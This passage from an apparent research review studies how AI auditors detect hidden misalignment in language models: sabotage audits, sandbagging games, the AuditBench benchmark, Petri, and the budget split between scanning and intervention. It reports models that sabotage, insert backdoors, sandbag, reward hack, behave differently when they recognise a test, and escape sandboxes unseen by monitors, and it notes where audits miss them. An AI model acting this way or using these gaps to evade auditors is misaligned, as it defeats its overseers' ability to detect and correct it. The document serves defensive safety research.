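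Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes a similar problem in an earlier exercise with four misaligned versions of Claude Sonnet 4. A brief manual review found highly concerning deception in all four. It also found concerning behaviour, to a lesser degree, in all four baseline models, which Anthropic attributes to how it had trained them.

False alarms matter more in practice than in a game where three of five models are saboteurs. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), 25 people audited the full records of AI safety experiments, some of which a human researcher had sabotaged. The auditors had AI assistance and 90 minutes per record. At one threshold, they flagged 51% of the sabotaged records and 31% of the honest ones, so a flag multiplied the odds of sabotage by only about 1.6. If 1% of real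 projects were sabotaged, fewer than 2% of those flags would be correct. At a more lenient threshold, they flagged 82% of the sabotaged records and 73% of the honest ones.

### How far the result extends

Five models are too few to estimate an error rate. An audit that caught only 37% of saboteurs would catch three out of three about 5% of the time, and one that wrongly flagged 78% of benign models would clear two out of two about as often. The transcripts are better evidence than these counts, since they show what each saboteur did. But a single experienced auditor read them, and other auditors might do worse.

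Some features of the saboteurs made the audit easier. Their sabotage spread to some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the agent more chances to see it. The agent also elicited confessions by writing the start of a model's answer and by inspecting its reasoning. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that these methods might work only on models trained in similar ways, although Bowman also found all three models taking openly harmful actions.

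Even so, Bowman missed some evidence. When prompted with "The next time I'm deployed", one saboteur continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors, but nobody discovered this during the game.

The largest gap is that a saboteur might conceal itself, either by recognising the audit and behaving well until deployment or by sabotaging in ways that look like honest mistakes. By April 2026, Anthropic had run four exercises of this general kind. Its audits detected the misaligned models in the first three but missed the one in the fourth, which misbehaved only under conditions that the audit did not create. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of models in use did detect that behaviour.

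METR (2026), an independent evaluator, raised a related concern when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6. It mainly disagreed with the report about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and pointed to some minor misbehaviour the assessment had not caught.

### A harder game: deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test, for example to hide a dangerous ability. It is hard to catch by reading the worst transcripts, because a deliberate wrong answer can look like any other wrong answer. The only evidence may be a lower average score, and the auditor doesn't know what the model would have scored if it had tried.

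In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied this problem at the UK AI Security Institute. A red team prepared two sandbagging models and three benign ones, and confirmed that the sandbaggers could do better than they normally did. It also gave some models harmless quirks, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to provoke false alarms. A blue team had to identify which models were sandbagging and on which tests. For comparison, it had a small Llama model it knew was benign.

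In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also fine-tune the models. The table shows the probability the team assigned to each model sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
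| Oak | Sandbagging on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

To win, the blue team had to give at least 90% credence that each sandbagger was sandbagging and at most 50% that each benign model was. This rule probably made its stated credences more extreme. By this standard, the team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

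The blue team had relied mainly on black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. The team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts. It also tried many system prompts, expecting a sandbagger to improve more than a benign model, but some benign models improved more than Cedar did. Different models responded to different prompts, so the Llama model was a misleading baseline.

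Yew was the most striking false positive. It was a copy of that same Llama model, padded with layers that do nothing so that it looked larger. The blue team knew the original was benign but found the copy suspicious, for instance because it repeated commands that had already failed. The rules barred the team from working out which model Yew came from, and its apparent size led them to expect more of it. An AI agent that read transcripts was just as suspicious of Baobab. The agent took Baobab's score of 49.9% on a science test as a possible sign that the model was aiming for an inconspicuous result.

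Reading activations worked better. The blue team used probes, simple classifiers trained to separate honest from deceptive statements by their activations. The probe scores were clearly higher for Cedar than for the benign Llama model across many tests, and no other model showed such a consistent rise. But double negatives also raised the scores, and the team didn't trust the probes enough to change its verdict. The probes also made Maple look suspicious, because the team had calibrated them on a small set of ordinary conversations. A later analysis with a larger and more varied set removed that false alarm.

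The quirks and the better-hidden sandbagging made the audit harder. In an easier trial game without them, the blue team spent 40 person-hours and used mostly the same black-box methods. It caught one of two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other, and cleared all three benign models.

In the second phase of the main game, the blue team fine-tuned models on one correct solution to a test question and measured how much their scores rose. Cedar improved so much that the team changed its mind about it. The team ran out of time to try this on the one test where Oak was sandbagging. It would have raised Oak's accuracy there by about 35 percentage points. But a rise in accuracy did not prove sandbagging, because Baobab also gained 10 points on the science test, as did the trusted Llama model on a reasoning test.

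Removing the sandbagging was easier than detecting it. Training on one correct solution restored both sandbaggers' full performance on the tests where they had underperformed. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models this way before measuring their abilities, whether or not they suspect sandbagging. They caution that a model that sandbags in pursuit of its own goals might resist such training, and that for open-ended work such as research, nobody may be able to write a correct solution to train on. According to the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, the promising methods also need deeper access to a model than developers often grant outside evaluators.

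## AuditBench: screening tools tested on 56 models with planted behaviours

Games with five models, like the two in the previous section, are too small to show which auditing tools work best. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare tools on 56 models. They gave the same AI investigator a different tool each time and counted how often it identified the planted behaviour.

### How the benchmark works

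All 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each of the 14 behaviours appears in four models, one for each combination of two ways of planting the behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess it.

To plant a behaviour by example, the team trained a model on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. To plant it by description, they trained a model on 40,000 synthetic documents describing invented evaluations that had found the behaviour in PRISM-4.

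Sheshadri and colleagues used two methods to train models not to confess. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used only confessions rewritten to reveal nothing. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) also used the original confessions, as examples of answers to avoid. In an earlier version of the work, they reported that KTO cut the confession rate from about 9% to 1% in models trained on conversations and from about 51% to 2% in models trained on documents.

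The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 that was told each model had a planted behaviour. It could always chat with the model and set the model's system prompt. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent had to make ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The team ran the agent 16 times per model with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

### Which tools helped

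The most useful tools changed how the investigator prompted the model. Text completion gave the model raw text to continue, without the usual chat format. User sampling made it write the user's next message. Prefilling forced its answer to begin with chosen words. The investigator wrote each input itself in the basic versions, but in the scaffolded versions a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs, and the investigator received all the responses at once.

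| Tool, in addition to chat | Runs with a correct guess |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Basic versions of the same three tools | 34.5–35.0% |
| Ready-made transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The basic versions were no better than chat alone, so the benefit came from the scaffolding. Some of that benefit may come from seeing more of the model's behaviour, because the comparison did not hold the amount of sampling constant. The 25,000-token limit excluded tool outputs, so an investigator with a scaffolded tool could collect 100 responses with one short request.

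The white-box tools, which use a model's activations, did less well, and none matched the best scaffolded tools. Besides honesty steering, they included sparse autoencoders, activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) and the logit lens, which translates activations from a middle layer into likely next words.

### How the target's training affects the results

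The investigator's success depended heavily on how the team had trained the target. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and SFT, but only 22.2% on models trained on conversations and KTO. In the harder group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with SFT and 82.6% on those with KTO. Since the four groups are the same size, its overall rate of 58.0% implies a rate of about 31% on conversation-trained models. Sheshadri and colleagues note that text completion matches the format of the documents. The tool may work well on document-trained models because it leads them to reproduce text like their training data, which describes the behaviour outright. It may work less well on a model that developed a hidden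 objective by itself, since that model would probably not have been trained on thousands of reports about the objective.

The white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with SFT, but lowered it by nearly four points on models with KTO. The team had tuned the tools on 12 of the 56 models, all with SFT, which may have exaggerated this contrast. Tuning can't be the whole explanation, though, since the white-box tools barely helped on conversation-trained models with SFT, which made up half of those 12.

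The four groups could also differ in how strongly the models show their behaviours, which AuditBench did not equalise. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines in military contexts, in small models. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. White-box tools still found the habits much more easily in some models than in others.

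The habits were often harder to find when the researchers mixed the relevant examples into the model's original training instead of adding them afterwards. They were harder still to find when the model had learned the habit by imitating another model. Szablewski and colleagues conclude that current model organisms are doubtful stand-ins for models whose flaws arise naturally. Their models had only about one billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in larger ones.

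### Why good evidence may not help the investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the investigator by checking whether its output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test did not help the investigator. The team calls this mismatch the tool-to-agent gap and gives three reasons for it.

Investigators often underused their tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered basic text completion, they never called it. When they had prefilling, they often started the model's response with words it would probably have used anyway, which revealed little.

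Investigators also neglected better leads to pursue false confessions, because models steered towards honesty often admitted to misalignment they did not have. On document-trained models with SFT, this lowered the success rate by 11 points compared with chat alone. The team had chosen the steering strength by how often the output was coherent and gave evidence of the true behaviour. This measure did not penalise false confessions, so a setting that misled investigators could still score well.

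Finally, investigators did not always recognise what the evidence meant. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but investigators asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model becoming increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, which investigators mistook for sycophancy.

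The introspection adapter that Shenoy and colleagues trained shows a similar gap. It correctly described the planted behaviour at least once for 50 of the 56 models, while the AuditBench investigator succeeded in 59% of runs with it, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in their comparison. A single correct description among many wrong ones is enough to count towards the first figure but may not help an investigator.

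Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less scaffolding.

### From a latent to a correct guess

A white-box tool clearly helped in one case. A document-trained model with SFT expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The investigator discovered this in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder showed latents related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy until the bias appeared.

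If the tool made no difference, a rise this large would occur by chance in less than 1% of comparisons. But AuditBench has 672 combinations of a tool and a model, so a few such rises would be unsurprising, and the team picked this example after seeing the results. The model was also one of the 12 they had used to tune the tools. The tool probably did help, because the latents were obviously relevant, but the improvement may be smaller on a new model. Other tools did even better on the same model, with activation oracles leading to a correct guess in 14 runs, and scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion in 15 each.

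### What ten guesses measure

A run counts as a success if any of the ten guesses is right, so an investigator that names the true behaviour along with nine false ones scores the same as one that names it alone. AuditBench therefore rewards a broad screen and penalises false leads only when they use up the investigator's time.

With the best tool, 58% of runs succeeded. If each successful run contained one correct guess, fewer than 6% of all guesses were correct. Some of the other guesses may still have been true of the model, because the team did not remove quirks that Llama already had.

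An agent allowed ten guesses can also succeed sometimes without investigating. For example, if it always gave the same list of common flaws, and the list happened to include three of the 14 planted behaviours, it would succeed on 21% of the models, about as often as the investigator did with honesty steering.

Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark has no negative controls and can't measure how often an investigator would flag a benign model. It can show which tools are good at getting the planted behaviour onto a shortlist of guesses, but an auditor would still need a second stage to find out which guess is right.

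Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) describe a possible test for the second stage in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They fine-tune a model on obvious examples of a suspected behaviour, but update only a small random share of the trainable parameters. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should learn to show it openly with fewer parameter changes than a model without it. The auditor has to know which behaviour to test for, but not what triggers it.

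The method distinguished seven of AuditBench's smaller models, based on Qwen 3 14B, from the original Qwen model. It worked best with 10–20% of the parameters, and the training examples only had to be related to the planted behaviour. But Kane and colleagues included only models that clearly showed their behaviours before this fine-tuning, and they have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

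### Petri as a screen

Petri is an open-source tool for searching broadly for bad behaviour. One language model, the auditor, turns short seed instructions into simulated conversations with the target, and another scores the conversations. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues ran the first version of Petri on each model, using each of the tool's 106 default seeds three times. They gave the investigator summaries of the 50 transcripts that scored highest for concerning or bizarre behaviour, and the full text on request.

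The summaries helped the investigator identify some behaviours but made it worse at identifying others. It identified models that defer to users even when the users are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone. But it identified models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60. Most of the default seeds give the target opportunities for sabotage, and few of the planted behaviours would affect how it responds to them. Investigators that read the summaries questioned the target only about a third as often, and half of them used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation.

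Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, for a total of 181. It also introduced more realistic scenarios and a classifier that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for rewriting. Together, these changes reduced by a median of 47% the rate at which Claude models said they were being tested. But the greater realism also made opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious, and some models missed them, so a low score could mean that a model did not notice the opportunity.

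Anthropic also warns that Petri scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on how many seeds could bring out a behaviour. Even comparisons require the auditor to have the same information each time. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used Petri to measure reward hacking, in this case unintended workarounds on impossible coding tasks. When they gave the auditor transcripts of the target on a related benchmark, the average score rose for all four auditor-target pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale. Giving the auditor only the benchmark's abstract produced most of this effect.

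By contrast, giving the auditor a real codebase lowered the scores for two pairs, from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8. Neither resource consistently changed the scores for sycophancy or compliance with harmful requests, and the transcripts made no difference when Slater and colleagues framed reward hacking differently. A better-informed search helps an auditor find bad behaviour, but the scores depend on the auditor's skill and circumstances as well as the target's tendencies, so a low score is weak evidence that a model is safe.

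In 2026, Anthropic handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. Petri's third version works with Bloom, a tool that tests a chosen behaviour in more depth, so auditors can search broadly with Petri and then use Bloom to study what they find.

### Checking the models for unplanned behaviours

An investigator can also find a real flaw that nobody planted. After first training the AuditBench models, Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model scan 11,060 of the investigator's transcripts for signs of unplanned behaviours. They then tried to reproduce what it found by sampling new responses from the affected models.

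The only reproducible finding was that some models kept writing after their answer ended and invented the user's reply. A classifier for this behaviour found it in 2,240 transcripts (20.3%), and all but five of them came from models trained with KTO. The team traced it to a bug in the KTO data, where an average of 11.2% of the training pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer.

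The team corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran all the experiments. In the worst-affected model, the share of test responses flagged for invented user replies fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and a manual check showed that the remaining cases were false alarms. This drop is strong evidence that the bug caused the behaviour. In the same test, the original Llama model and a comparable model trained with SFT never invented user replies.

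The other suspected behaviours recurred in less than 1% of about 17,000 new responses. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest they may have been chance events in sampling rather than side effects of training. Some drop in frequency is expected from selection bias, because the scan picked out transcripts in which something odd had already happened.

A rare behaviour can still be important. Two of the saboteurs in Anthropic's blind audit also committed blatant sabotage in less than 1% of ordinary coding requests. If a behaviour appeared in 0.5% of responses, there would be about a 37% chance of not seeing it in 200 new samples, yet it would occur about 5,000 times in a million responses. Resampling is a good way to find frequent flaws, but auditors should judge rare and serious behaviour by its content as well as its rate.

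The team also checked three of the retrained models for other side effects. On average, they kept 95.4% of the original model's performance at following instructions. But they sometimes made up information they had no access to, such as PRISM-4's number of parameters, or went off topic. The benchmark would give an investigator no credit for correctly reporting one of these flaws.

### Pooling the findings of many investigators

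AuditBench scores each run separately, but auditors can also combine runs. In 2025, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on the game that four human teams had played, which used a model trained to exploit reward-model biases. An AI investigator working alone solved the game 13% of the time. When the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

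Pooling helped because single investigators tended to fixate on their first hypotheses, even false ones, and separate investigators starting afresh could find different leads. The combining agent could then compare findings that no single investigator had seen together. Pooling broadens the search, but agreement among the investigators is not independent confirmation, because they share the same underlying model and tools. A misleading tool, such as honesty steering, could give many of them the same false lead.

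The researchers had also used this game to develop the investigator, so the rates may overstate how well it would do on a new target. They took steps to limit this but could not rule it out.

Two other agents resemble the two stages of a screen-then-confirm pipeline. The first held hundreds of conversations with a model to look for any concerning behaviour. It brought out seven of ten planted behaviours but also produced many suspicious transcripts for a person to review. The second took a description of one behaviour and built a test for it. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it, and most of its failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours.

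## Dividing an audit's effort between scanning and intervention

An auditor with a fixed budget must divide it between scanning many candidates and testing the few that stand out. The split has varied widely across the nine cases so far.

| Case | Candidates | Screen | Confirmation | Independence of the two stages | Known error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression genes | Almost 200 genes by 2013 | None; researchers chose genes by their biology | Replication, later in very large samples | New people, but journals favoured positive results | 96% of new findings were significant, 27% of replications |
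| Two-stage diabetes scan | 392,935 markers | Association in 1,363 people | The same test in 5,511 others | New people, same kind of measurement | About 39 of the 57 markers carried forward expected by chance |
| Replication of genome-wide hits | 1,652 loci | Association | Association in a second sample | New people, sometimes of different ancestry | 48% replicated; published effects predicted 91% |
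| *FTO* | 89 linked variants | Maps of active DNA, comparison across species | Editing one letter in living cells | High: a different method | None measured |
| JANUS | 7 to 41 properties of questions | Error rates compared with decoys | Error rates on held-out questions | New questions, same model and measure | With no real pattern, 2.6–8.5% of runs confirmed one |
| GPT-4o's misalignment | 2.1 million latents | Rise in activation | Steering | Different measure, same models and prompts | In four other models, 25 of 126 selected latents caused misalignment |
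| Claude Opus 4.6 | Activations at chosen tokens | Descriptions in English | Training-data search, attribution graph, steering | Different tools, same model | For four open models, the text did not support 76–93% of claims |
| Saboteur audit | About 2,100 transcripts | Automated scores | Two hours of human reading | Low: the same transcripts | All five models correct; the agent alone exposed one saboteur of three |
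| AuditBench | Open-ended guesses about 56 models | An investigator with tools | Comparison with the planted behaviour | Complete, because researchers knew the answer | 58% of runs succeeded with the best tool; false alarms not measured |

Most of these error rates come from studies where researchers could check the answer, for example because they had planted the behaviour or shuffled the data. Error rates are known least often for direct interventions, such as editing DNA, because researchers have seldom tested them on many candidates whose true status they knew.

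Rereading the same evidence is a weak confirmation, especially if the model wrote part of that evidence. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that tempt models to cheat. Automated graders flagged some runs, but peralice skimmed them and took the flags for grader errors because the model's account of its work seemed honest. A closer look showed that the numbers in the model's code differed materially from those it had reported.

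### A simple allocation model

A hypothetical audit has 10,000 candidates, 5 of which are real, and a budget of 1,000 units of computation. A base scan of every candidate uses 500 units, and real candidates score on average 2 standard deviations above null ones. Further scanning averages out noise, so this separation grows with the square root of the scanning effort. Each intervention takes 5 units and detects a real cause 90% of the time.

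If the auditor spends 75% of the budget on scanning, the calculation goes as follows.

1. **Separation.** The scan gets 750 units, 1.5 times the base effort, so the separation is 2 × √1.5 = 2.45.
2. **Number of interventions.** The remaining 250 units pay for 50 interventions, which the auditor uses on the 50 highest-scoring candidates.
3. **Cut-off.** About 48 of the 9,995 null candidates score above 2.59. With the real candidates that also do, this makes 50.
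4. **Passing the scan.** A real candidate's expected score is 0.14 below the cut-off, so it passes with a probability of 0.44.
5. **Detection.** The expected number of real causes found is 5 × 0.44 × 0.90, or 2.0.

In general, the expected number found is 5 × 0.90 × Φ(d − t), where d is the separation, t is the cut-off and Φ(x) is the area under the normal curve to the left of x.

| Share spent on scanning | Separation | Interventions | Chance that a real candidate passes | Real causes found | Found if extra scanning adds nothing |
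|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.41 | 150 | 22% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 100 | 37% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 75% | 2.45 | 50 | 44% | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 2.68 | 20 | 41% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

Intervening on 200 random candidates without a scan would find 0.09 real causes on average. Having a scan matters much more than the exact split, since any share between 70% and 85% yields almost 2.0.

The last column is for the case where more scanning doesn't always help. Averaging removes random noise but not a systematic blind spot. If a latent responds only to medical questions and the scan contains none, doubling the number of similar prompts won't reveal it. When scanning beyond the base scan has the same blind spot, the separation stays at 2 and it is best to stop scanning at 50%. An auditor should therefore use extra scanning effort to try new kinds of prompts or a different tool.

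The price of an intervention has surprisingly little effect on the best split.

| Share spent on scanning | Found at 1 unit per intervention | At 5 units | At 25 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 75% | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

An audit finds more when each intervention uses fewer units, but 75% remains the best of the four shares because the cut-off changes slowly with the length of the list. Doubling the number of interventions from 50 to 100 lowers the cut-off by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. Reducing the units used by the scan helps more. If the base scan used 100 units instead of 500, an audit that gave it half of the budget would find 4.4 of the five.

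The model leaves out false alarms from the interventions. At a 5% false-positive rate, the 48 null candidates tested under the 75% split would add 2.4 false findings to the 2.0 real ones. The model also assumes that the auditor knows the separation, but auditors could estimate it only from model organisms, which may be easier or harder to scan than a model with a naturally acquired objective.

### Moving effort to promising candidates

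Successive halving wastes less effort on candidates that already look unpromising than scanning every candidate equally. The auditor scans every candidate briefly, drops the lower-scoring half, scans each survivor twice as much, and repeats until few enough remain to test with interventions. Each round takes about the same total effort, because half as many candidates each get twice as much scanning.

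Even one cut raises the number of real causes found in the worked example from 2.0 to 3.4, with the same total budget and still 50 interventions. Suppose the auditor runs the base scan for 500 units, keeps the best 1,000 candidates and uses another 250 units to scan only those. The second scan gives each survivor five times the base effort, so its data alone separate real from null candidates by 2 × √5 = 4.47. A real candidate has a 0.76 probability of surviving the cut, and then almost always ranks among the best 50.

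The gain depends on the second round providing new information. If it repeats the first round's blind spot, the auditor again finds only 1.3 of the five real candidates. Early cuts are also final, and in this example the first one drops about 1.2 of the five. A latent tied to a rare trigger is especially likely to be cut early.

Some AI tools already shift effort this way. Google DeepMind's DISCO method drops weak candidate patterns early. LASER, listed in OpenAI's *Research and Releases*, repeatedly combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to select the conversations most worth evaluating.

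The auditor can also use the intervention results to decide how many components to test. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) rank components by attribution patching, a gradient-based approximation of activation patching, then test them in that order with activation patching itself. An auditor using this method can stop when further tests rarely find anything. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, a 70-billion-parameter model has 2.7 billion neuron activations, but the gradient scan takes only two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts.

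A high score is not the only reason to look more closely at a candidate. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, direct extra computation to components whose scores seem unreliable. If δ is the change in a component's activation, g the gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes, the effect on the output is approximately

g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

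Attribution patching estimates a component's effect using only the first term of a Taylor expansion. Zhang and Wang divide the size of the second term by the size of the first. When the result is near 1, the error may be as large as the estimate, so they flag the component and correct its score. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a version that made the correction in five small steps reduced the error by up to 82%.

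This can keep a component that successive halving would drop because its score is misleadingly low. But calculating the flag already requires the second term, and the simplest correction consists only of that term. Flagging therefore seems to save computation only when the auditor wants the more compute-intensive, multi-step correction.

### Testing candidates that the scan did not flag

Intervening on flagged candidates shows how many of the flags are false, but not how many real causes the scan missed. To estimate that number, an auditor also has to intervene on a random sample of the candidates that the scan did not flag.

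Researchers can also test a scan on known cases, but the result applies only to cases of that kind. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used manually identified examples to check a monitor that looks for cheating. AISI still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss other instances.

Testing a few unflagged candidates at random only slightly reduces the number of real causes an auditor can expect to find. In the worked example, moving 5 of the 50 interventions from the bottom of the list to random unflagged candidates lowers that number from 2.00 to 1.93. Five tests are far too few to measure the scan's miss rate, but an auditor who uses the same scan on many models can pool the results.

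When real causes are very rare, though, even a large random sample puts only a loose upper limit on how many the scan missed. If n independent trials produce no events, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because a rate of 3/n would produce at least one event about 95% of the time. Suppose the auditor tests 50 of the 9,950 unflagged candidates and finds nothing. Interventions detect only 90% of real causes, so these tests are equivalent to 45 perfect ones, and the limit is 3/45, or 6.7%. That allows for up to about 660 real causes among the unflagged candidates, although there are actually about three. The auditor can therefore use such a sample to detect a badly broken scan, but not to rule out missed causes.

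Testing candidates in groups covers far more of them. Kramár and colleagues set aside the components their scan ranks highest, then replace the activations of random subsets of the rest. If replacing many components together changes little, a large contributor is unlikely to be among them, and the team can put a statistical limit on how large any remaining contributor could be. STING-seq similarly silenced several DNA sites in each cell.

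In the worked example, 50 group tests of 199 latents each would cover all 9,950 unflagged candidates, and the auditor could then subdivide any group that had an effect. The scan is still useful because group tests can fail. Changing 199 latents at once could garble a model's answers, and opposite effects within a group can cancel out.

### How many trials a rare behaviour needs

The same arithmetic applies to behavioural tests. A behaviour with a rate of 1 in 1,000 has an 88% chance (1 − 0.999²¹⁰⁰) of appearing at least once in 2,100 independent trials. The blind audit of the saboteurs used about this many transcripts. If none had shown the behaviour, the 3/n rule would have put its rate below 1 in 700, which still allows more than 1,400 occurrences in a million uses.

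However, those transcripts came from only about 700 seed instructions, and transcripts from the same seed resemble one another. In the extreme case, a seed either always brings out the behaviour or never does. If 1 seed in 1,000 brings it out, the audit effectively has 700 trials and only a 50% chance of seeing the behaviour. Writing new seeds is then much more useful than running the old ones again.

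Scoring errors weaken the limit further. If the scorer recognises only 80% of the cases that appear, 2,100 clean transcripts count as only 1,680, and the limit rises to 1 in 560. False alarms create a different problem, because a scorer that flags benign models cannot produce a count of zero. Treutlein and colleagues used two graders to measure how often their models sabotaged work. One looked for subtle flaws and found some in the benign models too. The other accepted only clear signs, such as destructive actions that a mistake could not explain, and never flagged a benign model. An auditor could use the first grader to choose transcripts for reading and the second to set a limit on the rate.

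The 3/n rule also covers only the situations the auditor samples. Auditors usually write scenarios that invite bad behaviour, so a behaviour may be more common in an audit than in ordinary use, which would make the limit cautious. But if the model behaves better when a scenario looks like a test, the rate of bad behaviour in ordinary use could be far above the limit, however many trials the auditor runs.

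### Models can react to a test

A language model's answer can depend on how it interprets its situation, whereas a genome doesn't change when geneticists study it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs in a pre-release test, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

A model that considers whether it is being evaluated does not necessarily act differently. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved in safety evaluations and in similar situations from real use. The tasks were long, and the models had to respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles along the way. All six did worse in the evaluations, whereas models that behave well only when watched would be expected to do better. Telling a model that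 it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was testing made a large one. A wrong description shifted the results in the opposite direction from a correct one.

peralice found a strong effect from one added sentence, which told the model that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, went only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and chose this sentence because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier tests. The result may still agree with Hsu and Arnesen's, because the sentence hints at what the benchmark measures as well as revealing that there is one.

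The allocation model's blind spot is most serious when the audited model conceals an objective whenever it recognises a test. A behavioural scan and a behavioural confirmation will then both miss the objective, however the budget is divided between them, so at least one stage has to use activations or records of real use.

Changes between models also make old error rates less useful. AISI asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused to try (64% of Mythos 5.2's total), and the version tested had its safeguards off. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Even so,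 an auditor who had measured the monitor's miss rate on earlier models would have badly underestimated it for Mythos 5.2.

Auditors have a great advantage over geneticists, who cannot rerun a person's life with one letter of DNA changed. An auditor can copy a model, run it from the same starting point thousands of times, change one sentence or one activation, and compare the results. A copy normally has no memory of earlier tests, so the auditor can also check directly whether awareness of a test affects the results, as Hsu and Arnesen did.

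Being able to rerun a model makes experiments much easier, but it does not replace a replication cohort. A thousand runs of one model, like a thousand measurements of one person, show very precisely how that model behaves on those prompts, but little about other models or untested situations. Reruns also can't remove an error that is the same every time, such as one caused by the model recognising a benchmark's format.

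### Other differences from a genetic study

A genome-wide study tests a known list of variants, so geneticists know how many tests to correct for. Auditors often have no fixed list of candidates. They can count a sparse autoencoder's latents, but a different autoencoder would produce different ones, and the possible hypotheses about a model's goals have no definite number. Testing a sample of unflagged candidates can reveal which ones the scan wrongly passed over, but it can't reveal candidates that were never listed. Auditors therefore have a reason to spend part of the scanning budget on finding new candidates, even if the scan then distinguishes less well between the existing ones.

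Joint analysis does not carry over directly to audits either. Geneticists can pool the two stages because both estimate the same effect of the same variant. In an audit, the rise in a latent's activation and the effect of steering with it are different quantities, and we have no reason to expect them to be proportional. Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between the two among latents that had passed their scan, so combining the scan score with the steering result would only have added noise.

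Pooling makes more sense when the scan is itself an estimate of the intervention's effect, as in attribution patching. Zhang and Wang's Guided-AP measures the true effect of a small number of components, uses those measurements to learn how the gradient estimates tend to err, and corrects the estimates for the untested components. The interventions then improve the whole scan as well as deciding individual cases.

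A miss can also do more harm in an audit than in genetics. A geneticist who misses a variant can usually find it later in a larger study, while a company that misses a hidden objective may release the model. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless intervention, any candidate with more than a 1 in 101 chance of being real is worth testing. In the worked example with a 75% share for scanning, the lowest-scoring of the 50 tested candidates has about a 1.4% chance of being real, which is above that threshold, so the auditor should have tested more than 50. The best split between scanning and intervention hardly changes, so the harm from a miss is mainly a reason for a larger budget.

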